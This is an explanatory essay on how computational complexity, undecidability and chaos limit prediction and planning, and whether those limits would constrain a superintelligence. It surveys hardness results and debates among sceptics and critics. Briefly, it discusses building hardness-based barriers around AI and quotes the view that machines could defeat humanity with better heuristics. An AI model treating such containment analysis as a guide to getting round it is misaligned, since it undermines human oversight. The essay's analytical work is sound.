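# Computational complexity, irreducibility and the limits of superintelligent foresight

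## What does foresight require, and what can limit it?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory any machine needs to solve a problem. An older field, computability theory, studies which problems no machine can solve. Together with the mathematics of prediction, these fields identify limits on what any computer can work out, and several writers have argued that the same limits would apply to an artificial mind far more capable than a human one. The argument matters in practice because many people hope that such a mind, if it meant well, could foresee and prevent catastrophes such as an asteroid strike, a pandemic or a war.

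A superintelligence, as the term is used here, is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains but obeys the laws of physics and computation. The first half of this definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* The restriction to physical law appears in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which otherwise allows its imagined system unlimited computing power and memory. That assumption is useful for studying what a mind cannot know for lack of data, since any limit on such a system also applies to less powerful ones. But it leaves out the time that calculation takes, which limits what a physical machine can work out.

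### Four tasks

The word "foresight" covers at least four tasks, which an imaginary chemical plant can illustrate. The plant has n valves, each open or closed, and its engineer has a diagram from which she can work out whether gas leaks for any one setting of the valves. She may want to predict one event, such as whether the plant will leak tonight. She may want to estimate a probability, such as the chance of a leak this year. She may want to rule out a whole class of events by showing that no setting of the valves causes a leak. Or she may want a plan, meaning a rule for which valves to turn and when, that keeps the gas in.

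Success at one of these tasks does not ensure success at the others. An insurer can price fire cover for a city without predicting any individual fire. The engineer can correctly predict that tonight's shift will pass safely and still learn nothing about the settings that nobody will use tonight. A theorem about one task may not apply to the other three, so it matters which task an alleged limit on "prediction" concerns.

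### Laplace's demon and what defeats it

Laplace gave the classical picture of perfect foresight in his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyze all of this. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

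Laplace had astronomy in mind. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. According to Laplace, observation confirmed this. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. He considered probability partly a measure of that ignorance. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described.

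Each of the three conditions in his description can fail. Sotala names the same three failures as limits on any long-term prediction: data uncertainty, model uncertainty and computing time.

Laplace's demon knows the present state of everything, but real forecasters have incomplete information. A gauge may read 4.1, for example, when the pressure is 4.13. Such errors are usually harmless, but in a chaotic system small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This is the core of Heninger and Johnson's reply to Laplace. Exact data and exact laws might let us predict the future exactly, but approximate data about a chaotic system give approximately correct predictions only for a limited time. Their example is weather simulation, which after about ten days is less accurate than the historical averages for the place.

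Laplace's demon also has enough computing power to work out the future from what it knows. A forecaster with a complete model and perfect measurements may still have too little. The prediction may take more steps than any machine can perform, or the process may be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn its outcome is to run it.

The demon also knows all the forces, but the engineer's model may be wrong. If her diagram omits a pipe, no amount of calculation from it will reveal a leak through that pipe; she has to go and look at the plant. The no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats all others on every problem, bear on how anyone gets a correct model in the first place.

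Laplace also assumed, without saying so, that the forecast does not affect the world. His demon observes from outside and never tells anyone what it sees. If the engineer posts a notice that valve 7 will fail on Friday, and a mechanic therefore replaces it on Thursday, her forecast has made itself false. The problem is worse if an employee resolves to do the opposite of whatever she posts about him. She may know privately exactly what he will do, but no notice she can post about him will come true. Better instruments do not solve this problem, because the forecast itself changes what people do.

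More intelligence helps most directly with computation and with finding the right model. It helps with missing information only to the extent that a more intelligent system can build better instruments or extract more information from existing ones.

### How running time grows

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse operation, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with roughly the cube root of n (Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially,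 like 2ⁿ. A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but only in exponential time.

Checking one setting of the plant's valves is quick, but checking every setting of n valves takes 2ⁿ checks, because each extra valve doubles the number of settings. With 30 valves there are about a billion settings, and a computer that checks a billion per second needs one second. With 100 valves, the same computer needs about 40 trillion years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 50 valves in one second, instead of 30. For an algorithm that takes n² steps, the same speedup would allow inputs a thousand times larger.

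Physics limits how far more computing power can extend this search. Aaronson cites a rough cosmological upper bound of 10¹²² bits in any observable process. A machine that recorded one bit for each combination of valve positions it tried would reach that limit at 405 valves.

The line between polynomial and exponential time doesn't always separate fast algorithms from slow ones. Aaronson points out that an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is far quicker in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though such cases are rare among the problems people care about. Which problems can be solved in polynomial time also hardly depends on the computer's design. A notable exception is that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time some problems that have no known fast classical method.

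### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

A complexity class is a set of problems with a common bound on the resources they need. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Checking whether a given setting of the valves leaks is in P. Checking whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1 is also in P. Euclid's algorithm does this with at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

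NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof took to find. The letters stand for nondeterministic polynomial time, not "non-polynomial". Whether any setting leaks is one such problem, because if one does, a sceptic who is told which can check it by running it through the diagram. This is a form of the satisfiability problem of logic, SAT, which asks whether a formula built from yes-or-no variables has an assignment that makes it true. Sudoku is similar, since a finished grid takes seconds to check.

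For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer always has a proof that can be checked quickly. One example is the question of whether a plant is safe at every setting, since a single setting that leaks shows that it isn't. If the plant is safe, the engineer could prove it to the sceptic with a table of all 2ⁿ settings, but nobody knows a form of proof that is always short.

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. One example is whether an operator can always prevent a leak when the operator and a saboteur take turns fixing the position of one valve each until none is left. A single setting of the valves doesn't answer this, because the operator needs a response to every move the saboteur could make. A computer can answer it by playing through the possible games one at a time and reusing the same memory, which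 takes little memory but can take a very long time. Every problem in P is also in both NP and coNP, and every problem in either of those is in PSPACE.

In this toy world, finding a threat is an NP question, ruling out all threats is a coNP question, and planning against an opponent is a PSPACE question. Estimating a probability means counting. If all settings are equally likely, the chance of a leak is the number of leaking settings divided by 2ⁿ, which follows Laplace's definition of probability as favourable cases over possible ones. An exact count also shows whether there is any leak at all, so counting is at least as hard as finding one.

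### What "hard" and "complete" mean, and what nobody has proved

Theorists compare problems by translating one into another. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast method for Y yields a fast method for X. Sudoku, for example, reduces to the valve problem. Each valve stands for one statement of the form "this cell holds this digit", which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 valves, and the diagram is drawn so that gas leaks exactly when the open valves describe a correct grid that agrees with the printed clues. A fast method for finding leaks would therefore also solve Sudoku quickly.

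A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any input to any NP problem into a formula that some assignment satisfies exactly when the answer is "yes". Researchers have since found many other NP-complete problems, including route planning with a distance budget and the search for a short proof of a theorem. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them, and P would equal NP.

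Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, but no one has proved it. Theorists have not even ruled out that P equals PSPACE. The lack of a known fast method for a problem does not prove that none exists. Mathematicians had placed primality testing in NP by the mid-1970s, but three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is in P only in 2002, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

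AI systems have recently come close to the P versus NP question without settling it. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's version, which concerns the permanent, a sum of products that differs from the determinant of a matrix only in its signs. According to the proof, no arithmetic circuit can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the matrix. Software had checked the proof, but no human mathematician had yet done so, and the paper leaves P versus NP open. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade's view that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) adds that even a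 proof of P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

Any limit that rests on NP-hardness therefore depends on P and NP being different. If they are different, no intelligence has a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem. If they are equal, and the algorithm for solving such problems is practical, it can quickly find a leak or certify that there is none, because it always answers correctly.

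### Undecidability

Some problems cannot be solved by any procedure, even one with unlimited time and memory. One is to determine, for any program that might be put in charge of the plant and left to run indefinitely, whether it will ever open the main valve. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this kind of question correctly for all programs. His own version asked whether a program ever halts. If a perfect predictor of halting existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and, like the contrary employee, does the opposite of what is predicted: it runs forever if the predictor answers "halts", and halts otherwise. The predictor is wrong about that program, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

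Often only one of the two possible answers is hard to establish. An observer who waits long enough will see the program open the valve if it ever does, but no amount of waiting will establish that it never will. Logic has the same asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains that a computer can list all the valid formulas of first-order logic. Any valid formula therefore eventually appears on the list, but someone who waits for an invalid one may never find out that it is invalid.

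Undecidability matters less for preventing catastrophes, because a guardian needs to know whether one will happen within a given time. Whether a program will open a valve within a million steps, for example, can be decided by running it for a million steps. But a decidable question can still take too much computation to answer, as Kurt Gödel recognized in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. No algorithm can decide in general whether a mathematical statement has a proof of any length. A search through 2ⁿ strings can decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols, but for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search ended. The practical limits on a superintelligence are therefore more likely to come from complexity than from undecidability.

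### Three tests for a claimed limit

When theorists call a problem hard, they normally mean that it is hard in the worst case. They take the maximum running time over all inputs of a given size, and the typical input may be far easier. A theorem of this kind therefore doesn't establish that no superintelligence could protect anybody. The Sudoku translation above has 729 valves, so many that trying every setting would exhaust the resources of the observable universe. People still solve Sudoku puzzles, because they use the clues and never look at most of the settings. However, an adversary may choose difficult instances on purpose, as designers of ciphers do.

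Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons a superintelligence might have little room to improve on human performance. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so difficult that no one can do it well. Only the second reason supports the sceptic. Sotala points out that prediction can have limits without humans being close to them. If the best engineers can certify a plant with at most 40 valves and the true limit is 400, a superintelligence could still be far better at the job.

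Finally, some kinds of protection don't require the forecast that the limit rules out. A containment wall around the plant holds the gas whichever valve fails, so its builder need not know which valve will fail or on which night. She does need to know roughly how much gas can escape, but such quantities are often predictable even when single events are not. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can be predicted reliably even where their particular motions cannot. But if there is no wall, and safety depends on evacuating the town on the right night, protection does require the forecast that the limit rules out.

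## What has been proved about the difficulty of planning and prediction?

Theorists have classified several precise versions of planning and prediction by how hard they are to compute. In each version, the computer receives a complete description of the problem: the available actions, the starting situation and the goal, or the probabilities that link events. It doesn't have to discover how the world works, so any difficulty comes from calculation alone.

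### Planning from a list of actions

The simplest version of the planning problem involves no chance, opponent or missing information. It comes from STRIPS, an early planning program from the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem has a set of true-or-false conditions, a list of actions, a starting state and a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For toy blocks on a table, "C is on A" is a condition, and "move C from A to the table" is an action whose preconditions are that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Three blocks need 12 conditions and 18 actions, and b blocks need b² + b conditions and b³ − b² actions.

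Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This problem is therefore at least as hard as the valve game between the operator and the saboteur.

Planning can be difficult because even the shortest plan may be extremely long. Suppose the chemical plant has interlocks, so that valve 1 turns freely but any other valve turns only when the valve just before it is open and all the valves before that one are closed. Getting from all valves closed to only the last valve open takes 3 turns with two valves, 7 with three and 2ⁿ − 1 with n. With 40 valves, an engineer who made one turn per second would need about 35,000 years. No problem with n conditions requires a plan of 2ⁿ steps or more, because a plan that long would reach some state twice, and the planner could cut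 the steps in between.

A computer can still determine whether a plan exists without using much memory. It guesses a halfway state, checks whether the first half of the plan is possible, then erases that work and checks the second half, splitting each half again in the same way. With n conditions, it has to store only about n states at once. But it may have to try all 2ⁿ states as the halfway point at every level of splitting, which can take an enormous amount of time.

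### How a planning problem can encode a computation

To prove that planning is PSPACE-hard, Bylander had to translate every problem in PSPACE into a planning problem. He did this by translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that sits on one square, an internal state and a table of rules. One rule might be that if the machine is in state q and reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square to the right and goes into state r.

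The conditions of the planning problem describe the machine at one instant. Some record which symbol each square holds, others record where the head is and what state the machine is in, and a few more record that a rule is half carried out. When the head is on square 5, the rule above becomes three actions:

1. If the head is on square 5 in state q and the square holds a 1, mark the rule as under way and delete the record of the head's position.
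2. If the rule is under way and square 5 holds a 1, replace the 1 with a 0.
3. If the rule is under way and square 5 holds a 0, remove the mark and put the head on square 6 in state r.

Another kind of action makes the condition "accept" true when the machine stops with the answer "yes", and the planner's goal is to make "accept" true. The starting state has the machine's input written on the tape. At each step, the only action with any effect is the one that takes the computation forward, so a plan exists exactly when the machine would answer "yes".

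The translation stays small because it needs actions only for each rule at each square, not for every possible content of the tape. A machine with 100 squares of tape, two symbols and ten internal states has at most 20 rules, so 6,000 actions are enough to describe it. But it has about 10³³ possible configurations, and it may pass through an astronomical number of them before it halts. A fast general method for planning would find the result without going through them.

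No action in this translation has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, so planning is PSPACE-complete even when every action is that simple. Planning is easier when actions can make conditions true but never false. The shortest plan then has at most as many steps as there are conditions, and Bylander showed that the problem is NP-complete. He also found a few restrictions that make planning solvable in polynomial time. A slightly modified blocks problem meets one of them, since a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. However, finding the shortest plan for moving blocks is NP-hard.

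### Chance and hidden information

Planners usually face chance as well, and theorists model it with a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, actions that lead from one state to another with known probabilities, and a reward for each transition. The planner wants a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with a high expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If the planner always sees the current state, the problem is in P. The planner can find the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start.

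Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the planner can only partly observe the state, for horizons shorter than the number of states. The planner must then act on the whole history of observations. For an operator who sees only a gauge that reads "high" or "low", there are about 17 million possible histories after 24 hourly readings. Finding the best policy with a short description is still intractable if P and NP differ. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of NP and lies inside PSPACE.

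Even when the planner can observe the full state, planning is easy only relative to the number of states. A plant with 100 valves, each open or closed, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many for any algorithm that must visit each one.

The partly observed problem is undecidable when the horizon has no bound. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also covers approximate versions of the question. They adapted an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Each letter represents an action, and the string is a plan that the planner must fix in advance, without seeing the results of any action. Rote (2024) showed that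 the question is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary. Rote later reduced the number to six for automata that give each state a numerical score instead of a yes or a no. The undecidability comes from allowing plans of unlimited length, so a planner with a deadline faces the PSPACE problem instead.

### Agents who cannot compare observations

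Planning is harder still for a team whose members each see something different. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied agents who share a goal but act on separate observations, such as football-playing robots or the controllers of a power grid. They proved that deciding whether the team has a good enough joint policy is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time, though the proof itself may be exponentially long. For horizons shorter than the number of states, the theorem holds even with just two agents, and even if their combined observations would reveal the state exactly.

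The proof uses the puzzle of whether a square board can be covered with tiles of given types when only certain types may lie next to each other. A hundred binary digits can specify a board with about 2¹⁰⁰ squares along each side. The process gives each of the two agents a randomly chosen square, and each must name the tile that belongs there without knowing the other's square. If the squares are the same, the answers must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of passing only if they agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board.

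If these agents could share everything they saw at every step, they would be equivalent to a single planner who sees the state, and the problem would be back in P. A superintelligence made of many copies would face the harder problem whenever the copies had to act before they could exchange messages.

### Opponents

Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so theorists study a generalized version on an n-by-n board. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that this version is EXPTIME-complete, where EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. In the theorem as stated in the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, each side has one king and a number of other pieces that grows with the board, and the task is to determine who can force a win from any given position. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof, which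 starts from a game where two players take turns switching one of their own variables between true and false, and a logical formula for each player determines when that player has lost. Groups of chess pieces represent the variables and are arranged so that White can force a win exactly when the first player can win the formula game.

A large number of possibilities doesn't establish that a problem is hard, since there may be a trick that avoids most of them. Chess, for instance, isn't hard simply because it has so many possible moves. Fraenkel shows this with nim, in which players take turns to remove any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of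 3, 4 and 5, for example, the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3.

No polynomial-time method can solve n-by-n chess, because theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ. The proof resembles Turing's. A program with exponential time can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own text and return the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program agrees with it on every input. Even a game with simple rules can take exponential time to solve. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) shows this for Linear Chess, in which the pieces stand in a row and only the two at the border between the armies ever fight.

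### Inference from evidence

Prediction also means working out what the evidence makes probable. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity. Arrows run to each node from the quantities that directly influence it, and a table gives the node's probabilities for each combination of their values. Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact conditional probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the 1993 result covers estimates within a fixed distance ε of the true probability and estimates within a factor of 1 + ε. Randomised algorithms can't produce such estimates quickly in every case either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

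The plant example shows why a rough answer may be as hard to get as an exact one. Suppose each of the n valves is open with probability one half, independently of the others, and an alarm sounds whenever gas leaks. The alarm also goes off by mistake with probability 1/2²ⁿ. Now suppose it sounds one night. If no setting of the valves causes a leak, the probability of a real leak is 0. If even one setting does, a real leak is at least 2ⁿ times as likely as a false alarm, so the probability is almost exactly 1. Even an estimate that was off by 0.4 would distinguish these cases, and so would solve the NP-complete problem of whether any setting leaks. Simulating many nights doesn't help much, because the alarm may sound on only about one simulated night in 2ⁿ.

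In 1997 Dagum and Luby also gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, with a guarantee on the relative error, for a large class of networks: those without extreme conditional probabilities. Roughly, the chance that a node in such a network takes a given value can change with the values of its parents, but only by a limited factor. The plant violates this condition because the valves determine with certainty whether gas leaks. Huggins concludes that near-certain links make inference hard, and that inference is tractable when the quantities are really random.

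### What a trillion times more computing adds

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps to handle n binary choices, a computer that can perform B steps can handle log₂ B choices. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillion times more computing adds about 40 choices, whether the computer could previously handle 20 or 200. A planner who has ten options at each move and examines every sequence needs 10ᵈ steps to look d moves ahead, so the same increase adds 12 moves. With thirty options, it adds about eight.

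Faster computers extend brute-force search even less when agents are separated. Suppose that two agents each choose between two actions at each of five moves and get a reading of "high" or "low" between moves. Each agent needs an instruction for each of 31 possible histories, so there are 2⁶² joint policies. With six moves, there are 2¹²⁶. A computer that could barely search all the five-move policies would still be far from able to search the six-move ones if it became a trillion times faster.

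Better algorithms can gain much more than better hardware. In 2⁶⁰ steps, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n binary choices can handle 60 choices, while one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps can handle about 436. Similarly, a planner who can safely ignore eight of the ten options at each move can look 40 moves ahead with the same computation that would otherwise reach 12. Great intelligence would therefore matter most if it found such methods. P ≠ NP by itself excludes only polynomial-time methods that solve every case, so it doesn't rule these out.

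### What the theorems leave open

Most of these results are conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP or from PSPACE. The theorems about n-by-n chess and separated agents are exceptions, because P is known to differ from both EXPTIME and NEXP. The proof that planning is undecidable without a bound on the horizon is also unconditional.

Theorists don't expect quantum computers to change this picture much. Most doubt that they can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, though this is unproved. Quantum computers could factor large numbers in polynomial time, but few theorists believe that factoring is NP-complete. For general search, an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds a leaking setting among 2ⁿ in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. No quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it only tests settings and doesn't use the structure of the plant's diagram. If a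 quantum step took no longer than an ordinary one, a quantum computer could search the settings of 120 valves in about the time an ordinary computer needs for 60, but the time would still grow exponentially. Undecidable problems would stay undecidable, since an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though slowly. The proof that n-by-n chess is intractable applies to ordinary deterministic computers and has no known extension to quantum ones.

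The theorems also concern families of problems whose size grows without limit. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a finite table could list the right move for each, and the theorem about n-by-n boards doesn't establish how hard that table would be to compute or compress. Likewise, such theorems don't establish how hard it would be to prevent any single catastrophe. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that complexity classes are at least a rough guide to difficulty in practice. They consider mathematics, where infinitely many statements will always remain unproved and unrefuted, so finding proofs is a problem with endless instances. A guardian of humanity would also keep meeting new problems, but complexity classes would be a misleading guide if nearly all of those problems were easy members of a hard family.

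Some of the theorems apply only when the best answer is required. It is easy to find a plan for stacking blocks but hard to find the shortest one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem concerns whether a policy reaches an exact threshold of reward, though one that falls slightly short might be just as useful. But accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier, as the results on approximate inference and unbounded planning show.

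The proofs establish difficulty only for the worst cases, which can be very unusual. Bylander's hard planning problems encode computer programs, and an engineer planning a repair is unlikely to meet one. Bylander himself suggested that average running time might be a better measure than the worst case, and in separate work he showed that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

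## Do approximations and heuristics get round that difficulty?

Some sceptics have inferred from hardness results that a superintelligence could achieve little that humans can't. Their critics reply that nobody needs perfect answers to every case, and that heuristics, which usually give good answers but carry no guarantee, already solve enormous problems. This reply is largely right for problems that arise in nature and industry, but much weaker when an opponent chooses the problem.

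### The sceptics' case

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still cannot exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs atoms and molecules, for more than a few electrons. The fastest approximate methods are also the least accurate, and their running time grows with the square of the system's size.

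Naam applies this reasoning to AI that designs better AI. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. In the time the team took, the AI can do twice as much work, which is enough to design a successor √2 times as intelligent as the AI, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and no successor ever exceeds twice the first AI's intelligence. A post on Princeton's CITP Blog makes a similar point. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches only about T log T after time T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

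Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, wrote in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future* (Scientific American, 2018) that some mathematical problems will provably always be difficult or impossible for computers. He concluded that people who can extend what computers can do need not fear for their jobs. In 2025 he gave a different reason for doubt, according to Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights*. He thought human-level AI still needed "three to five miracles" because existing systems could not invent abstract concepts and reason about them.

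Keith Adams, who worked on the launch of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, makes the case without a growth curve. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and because it is a property of the problem, it applies to every solver, however clever. A good cipher forces anyone without the key to solve a hard problem, and Adams suggests building barriers around AI that rely on hard problems too. Even without them, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain an AI much as they constrain people. He concedes that nobody has proved P ≠ NP and that he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

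The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps that such arguments usually leave out:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. No agent can solve tasks in those classes except at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger ones than the others do.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
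5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent therefore has only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. The arrival of AI agents will therefore change little in the long run.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows, but he considers each of the first five steps doubtful or false, and he also disputes the seventh.

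### Hard problems with easy cases

The first two steps assume that every member of a hard class is as difficult as the worst. Myhrvold himself named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, and Branwen points out that these games are computationally hard in the way the argument requires. Training neural networks is another example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of labelled examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights. They don't need to fit arbitrary examples perfectly, and they can use a network much larger than the smallest that would work.

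Average-case analysis replaces the worst running time with the mean over some distribution of inputs. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items in random order, but it can need 500 billion if the items are in the worst order. However, real inputs may not follow the assumed distribution.

Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, assumes less. An opponent picks the worst input, small random errors disturb every number in it, and the theorist averages the running time over those errors. Spielman and Teng applied this to the simplex method, which finds the best plan under linear constraints by walking from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty had constructed problems with n variables on which the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 100 variables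 that is about 10³⁰ steps, though an ordinary problem of that size takes a few hundred. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average after the disturbance. The slow cases depend on exact numerical coincidences, which measured quantities rarely contain.

Some hard problems have special cases that are easy for everyone. Dean and Naibo mention 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every clause joins two statements with "or". The clause "a or b" means that if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true, so a formula can be treated as a set of one-way links between statements. The formula has no solution exactly when some statement leads through these links to its own negation and back, which a computer can check quickly even for millions of variables. With three statements per clause, the problem is NP-complete.

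SAT solvers exploit structure that nobody has described in advance. A solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values the clauses force. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and records a new clause that forbids that combination. In a formula with 1,000 variables, a recorded clause with ten of them excludes 2⁹⁹⁰ assignments. Branwen cites a planner that translates planning problems into SAT. In 14.5 seconds, it found a 20-step plan for a satellite problem with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, although planning in general is PSPACE-complete.

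The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Branwen reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, far too many tours to check one by one. Solvers instead look for a short tour and calculate a lower bound on the length of every tour. To find a short tour, local search starts with any tour and keeps exchanging a few of its links for shorter ones. This yields a good tour but doesn't show how close it is to the shortest. To get the lower bound, the solver lets the salesman use fractions of a road. This easier problem can be solved quickly, and its solution is never longer than the shortest real tour. The solver then adds rules that every real tour obeys and the fractional one breaks, for instance that any group of cities must have at least two links to the rest,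 which raises the lower bound. If the bound reaches the length of the best tour found, no shorter tour exists.

By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was provably at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour. That bound applies only to this map, and the same solver might do worse on another, whereas an approximation guarantee would cover every map.

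Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at recognising where it is, but Branwen notes that the owner can put barcodes on the floor. The robot then reads a number instead of interpreting a scene, and fourteen binary digits are enough to label 10,000 squares.

### More computing and small advantages

The third step, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems, depends on how the running time grows. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, which can be large. Leiserson and colleagues showed in 2020 that careful programming could multiply two large matrices about 60,000 times faster than a simple Python program on the same computer. That speedup lets a method that takes n³ steps handle inputs about 40 times larger in the same time, but a method that takes 2ⁿ steps to search n binary choices can handle only about 16 more choices.

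Better hardware also helps some methods far more than others. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion. A 2ⁿ search could then handle only 33 more choices, while a method that takes n² steps could handle inputs 100,000 times larger. The third step therefore holds for brute force but not for many of the methods people use.

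Branwen observes that Naam's ceiling also depends on fixed resources. In Naam's model, the ceiling would be ten times higher if every AI generation had ten times the computing power he assumes. Even with diminishing returns, the total effect can be very large. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each extra neuron may well have contributed less than the one before, but humans have changed the planet far more than cats have.

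Branwen objects to the fourth and fifth steps on the grounds that small advantages accumulate, especially in competition. From the ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, he calculates that Komodo would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, makes the related point that to defeat humanity, machines would need only better heuristics than the imperfect ones humans inherited from evolution, not a fast method for every NP problem.

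This argument works for contests, where relative skill decides the outcome, but it is weaker when applied to a guardian. The engineer at the chemical plant may predict leaks better than anyone else alive, but if she evacuates the town on the wrong night, being the best predictor doesn't help the residents.

The seventh step leaves out how easy it is to copy an AI. Branwen notes that a world-champion Go player takes more than 15 years to train, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program. Many copies of an AI could still change a great deal even if each were no better than a human expert.

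### Protein structure prediction

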